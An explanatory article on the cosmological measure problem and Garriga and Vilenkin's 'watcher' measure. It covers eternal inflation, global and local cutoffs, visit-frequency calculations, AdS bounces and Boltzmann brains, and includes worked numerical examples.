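# The Watcher Measure: Garriga and Vilenkin's "Watchers of the Multiverse"

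## What problem was the watcher measure meant to solve?

The watcher measure is a rule for assigning probabilities to events in a universe where every possible kind of event happens infinitely often. In *Watchers of the multiverse*, Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin (2012) proposed following the endless path of a single imaginary "watcher" falling freely through space and time. The relative probability of two kinds of event then depends on how often the path meets each. Cosmologists call any rule for assigning such probabilities a measure, and they need one because of eternal inflation.

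### Eternal inflation and its vacua

Inflation is a period of accelerating expansion that, on the usual account, came before the hot, dense phase of our universe. Eternal inflation is accelerated expansion that ends in some places but never everywhere. The state of space that drives the expansion decays at random, like a radioactive substance. But in any successful model, an inflating region grows much faster than it decays, so the total inflating volume keeps increasing.

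Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* gives a simplified picture with one dimension of space. In each time step, lengths triple, and a third of the inflating region stops inflating and becomes a local universe with its own big bang. Each of the other two thirds is now as large as the whole region was at the start of the step. So one inflating region becomes two, then four, then eight, and each step produces more local universes than the last. Guth argues that almost every model of inflation behaves like this. The conclusion is still theoretical, since nobody has observed another universe, and Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, notes that some physicists think it is obviously wrong.

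The local universes can differ from one another. A vacuum is a stable or long-lived state of empty space with its own energy density and its own physical constants, such as the masses of particles. If the underlying physics allows several vacua, a small region can jump from one to another by quantum tunnelling, in which a system crosses an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. A bubble of the new vacuum then appears inside the old one and expands, a process that Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares to boiling water. The set of all allowed vacua is called the landscape, and it appears to be enormous in string theory, a proposed unified theory of gravity and quantum mechanics. Vilenkin (2013), in *Global Structure of the Multiverse and the Measure Problem*, cites estimates as high as 10^1000 vacua. Eternal inflation keeps producing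 bubbles of every vacuum in the landscape.

What happens inside a bubble depends on the energy density of its vacuum. If the density is positive, the vacuum is called de Sitter (dS). Accelerated expansion continues, and further bubbles form inside. If the density is negative, the vacuum is called anti-de Sitter (AdS). The expansion reverses, and space collapses in a "big crunch", a singularity where the standard equations break down and every worldline (an object's path through spacetime) ends. If the density is zero, the vacuum is called Minkowski. String theory suggests that some Minkowski vacua are completely stable because an exact symmetry between types of particle (supersymmetry) protects them. In the standard picture, both AdS and Minkowski vacua are terminal, which means that no worldline passes from them to another vacuum.

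Much of the interest in this picture comes from its potential to explain the cosmological constant, the energy density of our own vacuum. The constant is positive and some 120 orders of magnitude smaller than physicists would naively expect. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated how large it could be before it prevented galaxies from forming. Astronomers measured it in 1998 and found a value not far below Weinberg's limit. A landscape populated by eternal inflation would explain this value as a selection effect, because most bubbles have a far larger constant and contain no observers. To turn that explanation into a prediction, physicists have to count observers and work out what value a typical one should find.

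### Infinity divided by infinity

In a finite universe the counting would be easy. If an event of type A happens N_A times and an event of type B happens N_B times, then

P_A / P_B = N_A / N_B.

In an eternally inflating universe, A and B each happen infinitely many times if they are possible at all, so the ratio of their numbers has no definite value. For example, two-headed cows are rarer than one-headed cows on any one planet, but the whole universe contains infinitely many of each.

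Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, use the whole numbers to show that fractions of an infinite set can depend on the order in which its members are counted. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the fraction of even numbers among the first N tends to 1/2 as N grows. The same numbers can also be listed with two odd numbers before each even one, as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on. Every whole number still appears exactly once, since neither the odd nor the even numbers run out, but the fraction now tends to 1/3, and other orderings give other values.

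The ambiguity does little harm with whole numbers, because they have a natural order that people can agree to use. The measure problem is that events in an eternally inflating universe have no such order.

### Global time cutoffs

A cutoff is a boundary that makes the counts finite before one takes a limit, and time seems the obvious way to set one. A global time cutoff is a boundary at one moment of time across the whole inflating region. One starts with a finite patch of space and follows a family of freely falling worldlines forward from it, each with a clock that starts at zero. One counts the events of each type that happen before the clocks show some time t, and then lets t grow without limit.

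The ratio converges to the same value whichever patch one starts from, because the late stages of eternal inflation do not depend on how it began. However, the value changes with how one synchronises clocks in distant places. General relativity provides no preferred way to do this, and different choices lead to different probabilities.

The two choices that have received the most attention are proper time and scale-factor time. Proper time is what an ordinary clock on the worldline would show. Scale-factor time advances by one unit whenever the space around the worldline has stretched by a factor of about 2.7. At a given proper time, a region that inflates fast has grown far larger than one that inflates slowly, so it contributes far more events, and the proper-time cutoff favours rapid expansion exponentially. The scale-factor cutoff doesn't have this preference, because both regions have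 stretched by the same amount at a given scale-factor time.

Such differences persist however late the cutoff is. Vanchurin and Vilenkin explain why in *Eternal observers and bubble abundances in the landscape* (2006). The number of bubbles grows exponentially, so at any moment a substantial share of them has only just formed, and whether these new bubbles fall inside the boundary depends on exactly how one draws it. Suppose that the number of bubbles doubles with every unit of time, and that a second boundary runs one unit later than the first through the regions where A happens and coincides with it everywhere else. The second boundary doubles the count of A relative to B, whether the cutoff is at t = 10 or t = 10 million, so the factor of two survives in the limit.

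There are also more technical difficulties. Gravity bends worldlines towards each other, and an event where they cross can have several times. Scale-factor time also runs backwards wherever space contracts. Freivogel considers the scale-factor cutoff consistent with observation but finds it implausible that its predictions should depend on the details of how worldlines move around our galaxy.

### Local measures and their starting points

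Local measures follow one timelike geodesic, the worldline of a freely falling object, and count only what happens near it, so they don't need a universal clock. Raphael Bousso's causal patch measure counts everything that could send a signal to the worldline. The "fat geodesic" measure counts what happens within a fixed physical distance of it. Part of the motivation for local measures comes from black holes, where physicists ran into contradictions when they applied approximate theories of quantum gravity to regions that can never exchange signals. The infinities of eternal inflation arise from such regions too, and Freivogel suggests that these infinities may be artefacts of the approximation.

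Local measures depend on where the worldline starts. Garriga and Vilenkin had identified this defect in an earlier paper, *Recycling universe* (1998), and they call it the basic problem of all local measures. A typical worldline begins in some dS vacuum, passes through other dS bubbles, and eventually enters a terminal one, so it visits only finitely many bubbles. One worldline might pass through three different vacua before it hits a crunch, while another enters a Minkowski bubble straight away. Their records differ, and neither is long enough for the influence of the starting point to wear off.

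The usual remedy is to average over an ensemble, a large collection of worldlines with various starting points. The answer then depends on the proportion of worldlines that start in each vacuum, which the measure itself does not fix. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that local measures "remain essentially undefined" until someone specifies these proportions.

Physicists have suggested several ways to choose the starting points. *Geodesic measures of the landscape* (Vanchurin) considers taking them from the bubbles along one of the rare worldlines that never terminate. It also suggests requiring that the distribution of starting points match the final distribution of bubbles. Freivogel reviews a third option, which is to start every worldline in the most stable dS vacuum. The argument for this option is that it makes the fat geodesic measure approximately equivalent to the scale-factor cutoff, and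 the causal patch measure approximately equivalent to a cutoff based on another time variable. But this justification depends on a global cutoff, so it again requires choosing a time variable.

The difficulty does not arise in the landscapes Vanchurin and Vilenkin studied, where every vacuum has positive energy and can be reached from every other. No vacuum in them is terminal, so each worldline visits every kind of vacuum again and again, and the frequencies of its visits do not depend on where it began. But the string landscape appears to contain many terminal vacua. Garriga and Vilenkin tried to recover the same independence from the starting point in a landscape with AdS vacua by assuming that a collapsing region bounces and expands again, so that a worldline can continue through the crunch.

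### Two tests that a measure can fail

A rule that gives definite probabilities may still give absurd ones, and cosmologists have used two kinds of absurdity to eliminate candidates.

A Boltzmann brain is an observer with false memories that forms by random fluctuation rather than evolution. Space in a dS vacuum has a tiny but non-zero temperature, so even very unlikely objects appear in it given enough time. Freivogel estimates that if our vacuum lasted long enough to run through its possible states, exp(10^123) copies of the Earth would fluctuate into existence within a single causal patch, compared with about 10^22 planets that form in the ordinary way. Almost all observers would then find themselves in an otherwise empty universe. We do not, so a measure under which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers conflicts with what we see.

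Youngness bias is a measure's tendency to give earlier events more weight than later ones. Exponential growth causes it because recently formed universes outnumber old ones at any cutoff. Under the proper-time cutoff, by Freivogel's figures, an observer is exp(10^60) times more likely to live 13 billion years after the local big bang than 13.7 billion years after it. This ruled out the proper-time cutoff, but other measures have a much milder form of the bias.

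These tests have ruled out some proposals, and by 2011 Freivogel counted only two or three distinct ones that still agreed with observation. Garriga and Vilenkin doubted that elimination alone would ever leave just one measure, which is partly why they looked for a change in the underlying picture of the multiverse.

### The problem today

The measure problem is still unsolved, as Janssen wrote in June 2026. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) also says the problem "has not been fully solved", but adds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. However, in its model every region ends up in the same vacuum, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is more severe when there are several vacua.

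Some of the inputs are also in dispute. Any measure that follows worldlines from vacuum to vacuum depends on how often each transition happens. In *The Lorentzian Geometry of Tunneling in Global de Sitter at Late Time*, Coudarchet, Freivogel and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard description of tunnelling has a strange consequence for some transitions between dS vacua, including every jump to a higher energy. It places the whole future multiverse in the future of a single tunnelling event. In their alternative description, a small bubble forms inside a large, old universe, as the usual picture of eternal inflation requires. This description gives the same transition rates as the standard calculation, which is reassuring for work that relies on those rates.

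Other physicists avoid counting events across spacetime. In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) derive probabilities from quantum mechanics, conditional on the data available to an observer. Their approach avoids the youngness paradox because the calculation does not depend on the volume of the multiverse. It does not rule out Boltzmann brains by itself, so to get a realistic cosmology they have to assume that none arise in an empty de Sitter vacuum.

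## How does the watcher measure assign probabilities?

The watcher measure starts from a single worldline that never ends. Garriga and Vilenkin assume that the landscape has finitely many vacua and is irreducible, meaning that a worldline can get from any vacuum to any other through some sequence of transitions. They also leave out stable Minkowski vacua at first. A worldline that survives every crunch then passes through each vacuum infinitely many times. The watcher can also distinguish only finitely many kinds of events, so it meets every kind that has a non-zero probability again and again.

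### Counting stories

A worldline has no width, while a laboratory measurement takes up space and time, so the rule needs a definition of "meeting" an event. Garriga and Vilenkin borrow the idea of a story from Guth and Vanchurin. A story is a description of a finite region of spacetime, precise enough that anyone who looked at a region could tell whether the story happens there. A story's domain is the smallest region needed to identify it. The watcher meets the story if the worldline passes through the domain.

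To find the relative probability of stories A and B, one first counts ν_A, the number of times that the worldline has passed through a domain of type A. One then divides by the cross-section σ_A, the three-dimensional volume that the story presents to the worldline:

N_A = (σ_0 / σ_A) ν_A.

Here σ_0 is an arbitrary volume, the same for all stories, which cancels in the next step. After doing the same for B, one follows the worldline up to a time t and takes the limit:

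P_A / P_B = lim (t → ∞) N_A(t) / N_B(t).

Without dividing by volume, large stories would get too much weight because a random worldline is more likely to pass through them. Suppose one method of making a measurement needs a cubic laboratory 10 metres across, and another needs a cubic box 1 metre across. If the two are equally common, a random worldline passes through the laboratory 1,000 times as often as through the box. Dividing by the volumes removes the difference.

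Vilenkin notes that slow experiments have a similar advantage. The cross-section is defined using an imaginary bundle of worldlines parallel to the watcher's, and it equals the volume occupied by those that cross the domain. For a laboratory at rest relative to the watcher, this is the volume of the laboratory. If the laboratory drifts past at one metre per second, an experiment that lasts an hour sweeps through about 360 times that volume. The cross-section therefore depends on the relative velocity, so different meetings with the same type of story can have different weights.

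This definition works only if spacetime is nearly flat across the story. For a story as wide as the cosmic horizon, the worldlines in the bundle can't all be parallel. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore trace the bundle back to a time when it was much narrower, measure its volume there, and multiply by the expansion since then. Stories that last longer than the expansion time raise a separate problem, related to youngness bias.

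The choice of time variable doesn't affect the probabilities, as long as the variable always increases along the worldline. A different variable changes the times assigned to the stories the watcher encounters, but not their order. Events on one worldline have a natural order, like the whole numbers, but events across the whole multiverse do not.

Vilenkin (2013), in *A quantum measure of the multiverse*, proposed a slightly different rule that needs no cross-sections. Each domain gets a centre, defined much like a centre of mass, and a story counts if its centre lies within a small fixed distance of the worldline. Being larger therefore doesn't make a laboratory more likely to be counted than a small box. Vilenkin also showed that this version agrees with the Born rule, which gives the probability of each result of a quantum measurement. If a measurement is repeated infinitely many times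 along the worldline, the results occur with the Born frequencies in all histories except a set of total probability zero. Deriving the Born rule from the measure takes further assumptions, and physicists still debate how to define the infinite limit in the argument.

### How often the watcher visits each vacuum

Nobody can follow the worldline and count, so Garriga and Vilenkin split the calculation into two parts:

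P_A ∝ Σ_j X_j N_A(j).

The visit frequency X_j is the fraction of the watcher's successive visits that are to vacuum j. N_A(j) is the average number of stories of type A, corrected for cross-section, that the watcher encounters during one visit to vacuum j. N_A(j) depends only on the physics of vacuum j and how long a visit lasts, while X_j depends on the whole landscape.

To calculate them, one ignores the length of each visit and adds one to a counter n whenever the watcher enters a new vacuum. Let T_ij be the probability that a visit to vacuum j leads next to vacuum i. If X_j(n) is the probability that visit n is to vacuum j, then

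X_i(n+1) = Σ_j T_ij X_j(n).

A further step leaves the long-run shares unchanged, so they satisfy X = TX, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. For a dS vacuum, these probabilities come from the tunnelling rates. If vacuum j decays to i three times as fast as to k, and to nothing else, then T_ij is 3/4 and T_kj is 1/4. For an AdS vacuum, the probabilities depend on what happens in the bounce.

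In an irreducible landscape, X = TX has exactly one solution whose shares add up to 1. Garriga and Vilenkin prove this with the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result about tables of non-negative numbers. There is also an intuitive reason. Wherever two watchers start, both eventually enter, say, vacuum 7, and from then on their futures have the same statistics. Each made only finitely many visits before that, so the effect of those visits on the long-run shares shrinks to zero.

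The argument fails if the landscape splits into sectors with no route between them. The measure then gives probabilities within each sector, but the probability of being in a given sector depends on how the universe began.

### A landscape with three vacua

Garriga and Vilenkin illustrate the calculation with three vacua: A is AdS, while B and C are both dS, with a much higher energy density in C. (The letters now stand for vacua, not stories.) B can decay to A or jump up to C, while C can only decay to B. After a crunch in A, the bounce leads to B with probability Q_B or to C with probability Q_C. The equation X = TX becomes

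X_A = T_AB X_B,

X_B = T_BC X_C + Q_B X_A,

X_C = T_CB X_B + Q_C X_A.

Suppose B decays to A 99% of the time and jumps to C 1% of the time, while C always goes to B. Then T_AB = 0.99, T_CB = 0.01 and T_BC = 1. The first equation gives X_A = 0.99 X_B. If half of all bounces lead to C, the third gives X_C = 0.01 X_B + 0.5 × 0.99 X_B = 0.505 X_B. Since the shares add up to 1, about 39.7% of visits are to A, 40.1% to B and 20.2% to C.

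If bounces never lead to C, the shares are 49.5%, 50% and 0.5%. Every second visit is then to B, so B's long-run share is exactly one half, even though the probability of finding the watcher in B at step n can alternate forever.

The bounce therefore has a large effect on predictions. Suppose the watcher meets as many observers per visit in B as in C, and none in A. The probability that an observer lives in C is then about 34% in the first case and 1% in the second. The contrast would be far greater with realistic numbers, because upward jumps are exponentially rare. If the chance of a jump from B to C were 10^-100 instead of 1%, C would still receive 20% of the visits in the first case, but only a fraction 5 × 10^-101 in the second.

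The share of visits is different from the share of time. If τ_J is the average length of a visit to vacuum J, the share of time spent there is

f_J = X_J τ_J / Σ_I X_I τ_I.

Suppose that half of all bounces lead to C, and that a visit to B lasts 1,000 times as long as a visit to C. The watcher visits B twice as often as C but spends about 2,000 times as long there in total. The length of a visit matters for a story that can happen at any moment, because N_A(j) then grows with that length. It makes little difference for a story that can happen only soon after a bubble forms.

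The share of time also depends on the clock, as Vilenkin points out in the quantum paper. If space in C expands 1,000 times as fast as in B, scale-factor time runs 1,000 times as fast there. A visit to C is then as long as a visit to B by that clock, so the watcher spends only twice as long in B as in C. The transition probabilities, and therefore the visit frequencies, are the same with either clock.

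### Other measures that follow a worldline

An endless worldline removes the need to choose a starting point, and one could combine it with any of the older rules about how much of its surroundings to count. Garriga and Vilenkin considered this but found faults in those rules, so they decided to count only the stories that the worldline crosses.

The causal patch measure, which counts everything that could send a signal to the worldline, tends to predict the wrong sign for the cosmological constant. A patch can contain many more observers when the constant is negative, because a positive constant causes accelerated expansion that eventually carries most matter out of the patch. Salem (2009), in *Negative vacuum energy densities and the causal diamond measure*, calculated the size of the effect, counting only galaxies with the same mass, density and age as the Milky Way, and only before their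 universe began to collapse. Even so, 99.6% of the observers in such galaxies would measure a smaller constant than ours, and most would find a negative one. The figure may be too high, because galaxies collide more often in those universes and the collisions could prevent observers from evolving.

As Garriga and Vilenkin write, the fat geodesic measure, which counts events within a fixed distance of the worldline, avoids this concentration of probability at negative values very close to zero. But it favours negative cosmological constants for another reason, as Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues found in *Geometric origin of coincidences and hierarchies in the landscape* (2010). A tube of fixed width around the worldline holds more matter where matter is denser, and density rises steeply as a universe collapses. *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011) notes that the amount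 of matter in the tube becomes infinite at the singularity. A bounce would keep it finite, but the preference for dense regions would remain.

This matters for the watcher measure too, since a worldline also crosses more stories where matter is denser. Garriga and Vilenkin expect their measure to fit observation as well as the fat geodesic measure does, because the two are so similar. Vilenkin reports that a preliminary analysis gives the right prediction for the cosmological constant, but adds that nobody had yet studied the measure's predictions in detail. The result of Bousso and colleagues is also inconclusive, because it depends on how many observers can form in a collapsing universe, which they say is very hard to estimate.

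The fat geodesic measure has a further difficulty with the width of the tube. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang introduced the measure in *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) to reproduce the scale-factor cutoff with a single worldline. An endless worldline passes through every vacuum, including those that expand fastest and have the smallest horizons. The tube must be narrower than the smallest horizon to be well defined, so it is much thinner than an atom and cannot contain any macroscopic story.

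Widening the tube only in low-energy vacua, where observers can live, might not help enough. Boltzmann brains might form in vacua with horizons of about a centimetre, and a tube that included them could be no wider than that. The watcher measure avoids this problem because it has no tube. The two measures give nearly the same answers when the tube is much wider than the stories but much narrower than the scale on which matter clusters.

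*Physical Theories, Eternal Inflation, and Quantum Universe* (Nomura 2011) describes the entire multiverse from the viewpoint of a single observer. In the simplified version, one sends out many worldlines from an initial surface and looks at the past light cone of each point on them, which contains everything that could have affected that point. One keeps the light cones that match what we already know, and the probability of some further property is the fraction of these that have it. The result does not depend on a time variable. However, almost all of Nomura's worldlines end, so the probabilities depend on the initial state, which a separate theory must supply.

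Nomura suggests counting an observation when the worldline passes through the observer's head at the appropriate time. Garriga and Vilenkin object that many observations don't belong to one head, such as the High-Z Supernova Search Team's measurement of the density of dark energy, which involved many people over a long period. The rule may also favour larger observers. Observers might be smaller in a vacuum with stronger gravity, so a worldline would hit their heads less often. The cross-section correction removes this bias.

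### Bounce probabilities instead of initial conditions

The three-vacuum example shows that predictions depend heavily on where bounces lead. Schwartz-Perlov (2013), in *Phenomenology of the Watcher measure in the Bousso-Polchinski landscape*, explored this in a model with nine vacua. In the Bousso-Polchinski landscape, a simplified version of the string landscape, each vacuum has a whole number of units of several fluxes (fields that run through the extra dimensions of space), and more flux means higher energy. The model has two fluxes with zero, one or two units each, which gives a grid of three by three:

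| | 0 units of flux 2 | 1 unit of flux 2 | 2 units of flux 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units of flux 1 | 1 (AdS) | 2 (AdS) | 3 (dS) |
| 1 unit of flux 1 | 4 (AdS) | 5 (dS) | 6 (dS) |
| 2 units of flux 1 | 7 (dS) | 8 (dS) | 9 (dS) |

A decay removes one unit of one flux, so it moves the watcher one square up or to the left. Schwartz-Perlov ignores upward jumps in energy, which are extremely rare, and assumes that where two decays are possible, they are equally likely. She also assumes that the bounce probabilities are the same for all three AdS vacua. The vacua of interest are 3, 5 and 7, because every decay from them leads to an AdS vacuum. She expects any habitable vacuum in a larger landscape to share this property.

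If every bounce leads to vacuum 9, the watcher moves next to 6 or 8, each half the time. From 6 it moves to 3 or 5, and from 8 to 5 or 7. It therefore reaches 5 after half of all bounces, and 3 and 7 after a quarter each, so it visits 5 twice as often as 3 or 7. If bounces lead to all six dS vacua equally often, the ratio falls to 10/7, or about 1.43. If every bounce leads to vacuum 5, the watcher visits 3 or 7 only after a rare upward jump.

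In all three cases, the watcher's starting vacuum does not affect the long-run shares, so the measure is independent of initial conditions in the sense that Garriga and Vilenkin intend. But the bounce probabilities play the role that initial conditions play in other measures, and when they are the same for every AdS vacuum, the mathematics is identical. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that Vanchurin had already found the same formula for an ensemble of worldlines that end in AdS vacua. Joined end to end, these finite histories look like the history of one endless watcher, with the distribution of starting points in place of the bounce probabilities.

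Schwartz-Perlov expects the correspondence to hold in much larger landscapes. If bounces lead mainly to high-energy vacua, the watcher measure should give the same predictions as the causal patch measure with worldlines that start in high-energy vacua. Both assign higher probabilities to low-energy vacua with similar amounts of each flux, because many more chains of decays lead to them.

One argument for preferring the watcher measure is that bounce probabilities could in principle be calculated. They follow from the physics of very dense matter and spacetime, so a good enough theory of that physics would determine them. This is an advantage over a measure that needs a starting point but provides no way to find one. The advantage is smaller over a measure combined with a theory of how the universe began, which might determine the starting points too, although physicists disagree about what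 that theory should be.

For now, the watcher measure may even require more choices than an ensemble of finite worldlines. The ensemble needs one list of starting probabilities, whereas the watcher measure needs a separate list for every AdS vacuum in the landscape, unless all crunches lead to the same mix of vacua.

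## Can the worldline go on for ever, and does that remove Boltzmann brains?

The watcher's worldline is endless only if AdS crunches bounce. Garriga and Vilenkin assume that they do, because some unknown effect stops the collapse at very high density. By then the fields in the collapsing region probably have enough energy to cross the barriers between vacua, so different parts of the region can emerge in different vacua. Garriga and Vilenkin don't model any of this, so the bounce probabilities are unknown inputs.

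### Why a bounce is difficult

General relativity makes bounces hard to achieve. Battefeld and Peter (2014), in *A Critical Review of Classical Bouncing Cosmologies*, explain why with an equation for the expansion rate H, which is negative while space contracts and positive while it expands. In units that remove the constants,

dH/dt = K/a² − (ρ + P)/2.

Here a is the scale factor, which measures the size of space, ρ is the energy density and P is the pressure. K is 1, 0 or −1 for space with positive, zero or negative curvature. A bounce takes H from negative to positive, so the right-hand side must be positive. But space inside a bubble has negative curvature, so the first term is negative, and ρ + P would have to fall below −2/a². For ordinary matter, ρ + P is never negative, a rule called the null energy condition. Fields that break this rule tend to have negative kinetic energy, which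 makes them unstable. Battefeld and Peter found some promising ways to avoid the instability, but nobody had derived any of them from string theory.

*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), which discusses replacing the Big Bang with a bounce, describes this as still the standard view of what a bounce needs. The other possibility is that gravity itself behaves differently at high density. Strumia and Teresi (2019) write in *Cosmological constant* that nobody knows how the singularity in an AdS crunch resolves, and they too treat the bounce as an assumption.

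### Models of an AdS bounce

Garriga, Vilenkin and Zhang (2013), in *Non-singular bounce transitions in the multiverse*, modified the law of gravity by hand. In general relativity, the square of the expansion rate inside a bubble is ρ/3 + 1/a². They multiplied this by a factor that vanishes at a critical density ρ_c:

H² = (ρ/3 + 1/a²)(1 − ρ/ρ_c).

At 1% of the critical density the extra factor is 0.99, so gravity behaves almost normally. At the critical density H is zero, and contraction turns into expansion. Garriga and Vilenkin chose the equation because it produces a bounce; they did not derive it from a theory of quantum gravity.

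The vacua in their model are valleys in the potential energy of a single field, which behaves like a ball rolling over hills. Expansion slows the field down and contraction speeds it up. When space shrinks by a factor of ten in each direction, the field's kinetic energy density grows a millionfold. In one simulated history, the field tunnels from a dS vacuum into an AdS valley, oscillates there, and picks up speed as the bubble collapses. Around the bounce it passes back over the original vacuum and a second AdS valley, then settles in another dS vacuum. From other starting points it needs two bounces to reach a dS vacuum. The distance the field travels is often comparable to the full range that such a field has in string theory, so a bounce could take it to remote parts of the landscape. This assumes that the barriers between vacua are low compared with the critical density.

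In *Non-singular AdS-dS transitions in a landscape scenario*, Gupt and Singh (2013) used equations from loop quantum cosmology, which applies a proposed quantum theory of gravity to simple, uniform universes. These equations limit the density to 41% of the Planck density, the scale at which quantum gravity becomes important. In landscapes with one AdS valley and one or two dS valleys, Gupt and Singh found histories in which the bubble bounces and the field settles in a dS valley.

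But avoiding the singularity does not guarantee this outcome. In the same theory with flat space, the universe bounces but never passes from AdS to dS. Even in negatively curved space, some choices of parameters may keep the field oscillating around the AdS valley for ever. A watcher in such a bubble would survive every crunch but never visit another vacuum.

The two groups also disagree about the equations. Garriga and colleagues considered the loop-quantum-cosmology equation for negatively curved space and rejected it, because it makes even empty, flat spacetime bounce when described in expanding coordinates. It also prevents the scale factor from being zero at the start of a new bubble, where it should be. Gupt and Singh accept that a better derivation might change the equation, but they expect the same general behaviour. They leave open whether loop quantum cosmology allows such a landscape.

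*AdS cycles in eternally inflating background* (Liu and Piao, 2014) examines small irregularities inside the bubble, which grow during contraction and stay roughly constant during expansion, so each cycle multiplies them. Liu and Piao conclude that a bubble that keeps landing in AdS vacua breaks up within two or three cycles, and that its fragments can end in different vacua. This supports the watcher picture, in which a crunch has several possible outcomes. However, their model uses a field with negative kinetic energy to produce the bounce, and their approximation fails once the irregularities become large, which is when the bubble breaks up. Garriga and colleagues had found that such a break-up was possible in some models but not inevitable.

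These results show that a worldline can pass from an AdS vacuum to a dS one under suitable equations, but not that those equations describe nature. There may also be crunches much larger than a bubble. Coudarchet and colleagues describe a type of tunnelling with an unstable boundary between the two vacua, after which all of space collapses. They conclude that if such events can happen, the usual late-time multiverse does not exist. The watcher could then continue only if that crunch also bounced.

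### A beginning in the past

The worldline probably has a beginning, even if it has no end. In 2003 Borde, Guth and Vilenkin proved that a worldline cannot extend infinitely far into the past if space has, on average, expanded along it. The theorem might not apply if there are bounces, because space also contracts along a worldline that passes through AdS bubbles.

Vilenkin and Zhang (2014) tested this in *Past incompleteness of a bouncing multiverse* by following light rays backwards through a series of dS and AdS regions. No time passes along a light ray, so they measured its length with the affine parameter instead. Each step back into an earlier bubble multiplies the contribution to this length by a factor less than one. If the factor averages 1/2, for example, the average contributions shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the average total is twice the first term. The length is therefore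 finite for all light rays, except perhaps a set with total probability zero, and the multiverse must have had some sort of beginning.

The calculation ignores collisions between bubbles, the gravity of their walls, and irregularities inside them. Liu and Piao suggest that the break-up of AdS bubbles might be a reason to revisit the calculation. Vilenkin and Zhang also mention a possible exception, in which the multiverse grows from a static or oscillating seed that has always existed. But such seeds are generally unstable, so it is hard to see how one could have lasted forever.

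We can't tell what lies beyond the edge of an incomplete past just from knowing that it is incomplete. Ferreira, Pinto-Neto and Xavier (2025), in *Bouncing completion of eternal inflation*, studied the edge of a spatially flat inflating region. They found that one can extend spacetime locally beyond this edge without violating the null energy condition, and that the extension must contain a bounce. This bounce would come before inflation and is separate from the bounces in AdS bubbles.

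A beginning does little harm to the watcher measure, which only needs an endless future and does not depend on where the worldline starts.

### Worldlines that get stuck

Stable Minkowski vacua never collapse, so they remain terminal even if crunches bounce. If the landscape contains any, almost every worldline eventually gets stuck in one. Exceptions exist, but they have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen worldline has zero probability of being one.

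Garriga and Vilenkin solve this by following one of the exceptions. This means removing the Minkowski vacua from the transition matrix and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Suppose a dS vacuum decays to a stable Minkowski vacuum 90% of the time, to one AdS vacuum 6% of the time, and to a second AdS vacuum 4% of the time. After rescaling, the watcher goes to the first AdS vacuum 60% of the time and to the second 40%.

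Under this rule, anything that happens in a stable Minkowski vacuum has probability zero. Garriga and Vilenkin defend this by arguing that the supersymmetry that stabilises these vacua also prevents complex chemistry, so nobody could make observations there. But a young Minkowski bubble may go through inflation and a hot phase before it becomes supersymmetric, and observers could live in it during that time. The watcher can visit this phase and leave through a new bubble. Including such visits would mean changing the equations, and Garriga and Vilenkin don't work out the changes. Leonard Susskind's "census taker" measure, by contrast, follows observers who stay in Minkowski vacua for ever.

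If AdS crunches are real singularities, Garriga and Vilenkin see no alternative to using an ensemble of worldlines, which brings back the problem of choosing where the worldlines start. Of the two most popular quantum theories of the universe's origin, the tunnelling wave function favours high-energy vacua, while the Hartle-Hawking wave function favours low-energy ones.

### Why equilibrium leads to Boltzmann brains

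An endless worldline creates a danger of its own, because there is time for even the rarest fluctuations. The danger is clearest in a landscape with only dS vacua. Garriga and Vilenkin show that the share of time the watcher spends in vacuum j is then

f_j ∝ H_j³ exp(S_j), with S_j = π/H_j².

H_j is the expansion rate of the vacuum in Planck units, which set the basic constants of gravity and quantum theory to 1. S_j is the vacuum's entropy, the logarithm of the number of microscopic states a horizon-sized region can have. A lower energy density means slower expansion and higher entropy. If H is 0.2 in one vacuum and 0.1 in another, their entropies are about 79 and 314, and the watcher spends roughly 10^101 times as long in the second.

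This distribution is very close to thermal equilibrium. It follows from an approximate symmetry called detailed balance, which means that transitions between any two microscopic states are about equally frequent in both directions. A vacuum with many microscopic states is therefore easy to enter and hard to leave, so the watcher spends nearly all its time in the lowest-energy dS vacuum, which has the most states. Ordinary observers can then appear only if the vacuum jumps to a much higher energy and inflation, a hot big bang and evolution follow. A fluctuation that produces just a brain is far more likely, so Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers.

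Bounces can prevent this because there is no reason for them to obey detailed balance, even approximately. A crunch can send the watcher to a high-energy vacuum without a rare upward jump, as it did in the three-vacuum example. The watcher then moves down through vacua of increasing entropy until the next crunch, so time keeps a clear direction. Terminal vacua also disturb the equilibrium in the standard picture, but Garriga and Vilenkin consider it unclear whether they disturb it enough to solve the problem in a typical landscape.

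### Where the bounces must lead

Whether bounces help remove Boltzmann brains depends on which vacua they are most likely to lead to. Garriga and Vilenkin compare three possibilities, assuming for simplicity that the probability Q_j of a crunch leading to dS vacuum j is the same for every crunch.

If Q_j is proportional to exp(−S_j), a bounce is more likely to lead to a vacuum with low entropy and therefore high energy. Of the two vacua above, the one with the higher energy would be about 10^102 times as likely to come next. The watcher would repeatedly start in a high-energy vacuum and pass through vacua of lower energy, some of which go through inflation, form galaxies and produce observers. This is compatible with what we see.

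If Q_j is the same for every dS vacuum, bounces favor neither high-entropy nor low-entropy vacua. This is also acceptable, since a reasonable share of bounces lead to high-energy vacua.

If Q_j is proportional to exp(+S_j), the watcher nearly always emerges in the lowest-energy dS vacuum. Ordinary observers again appear only after an extremely rare upward jump, so Boltzmann brains outnumber them. Garriga and Vilenkin conclude that observation rules out this distribution in a generic landscape.

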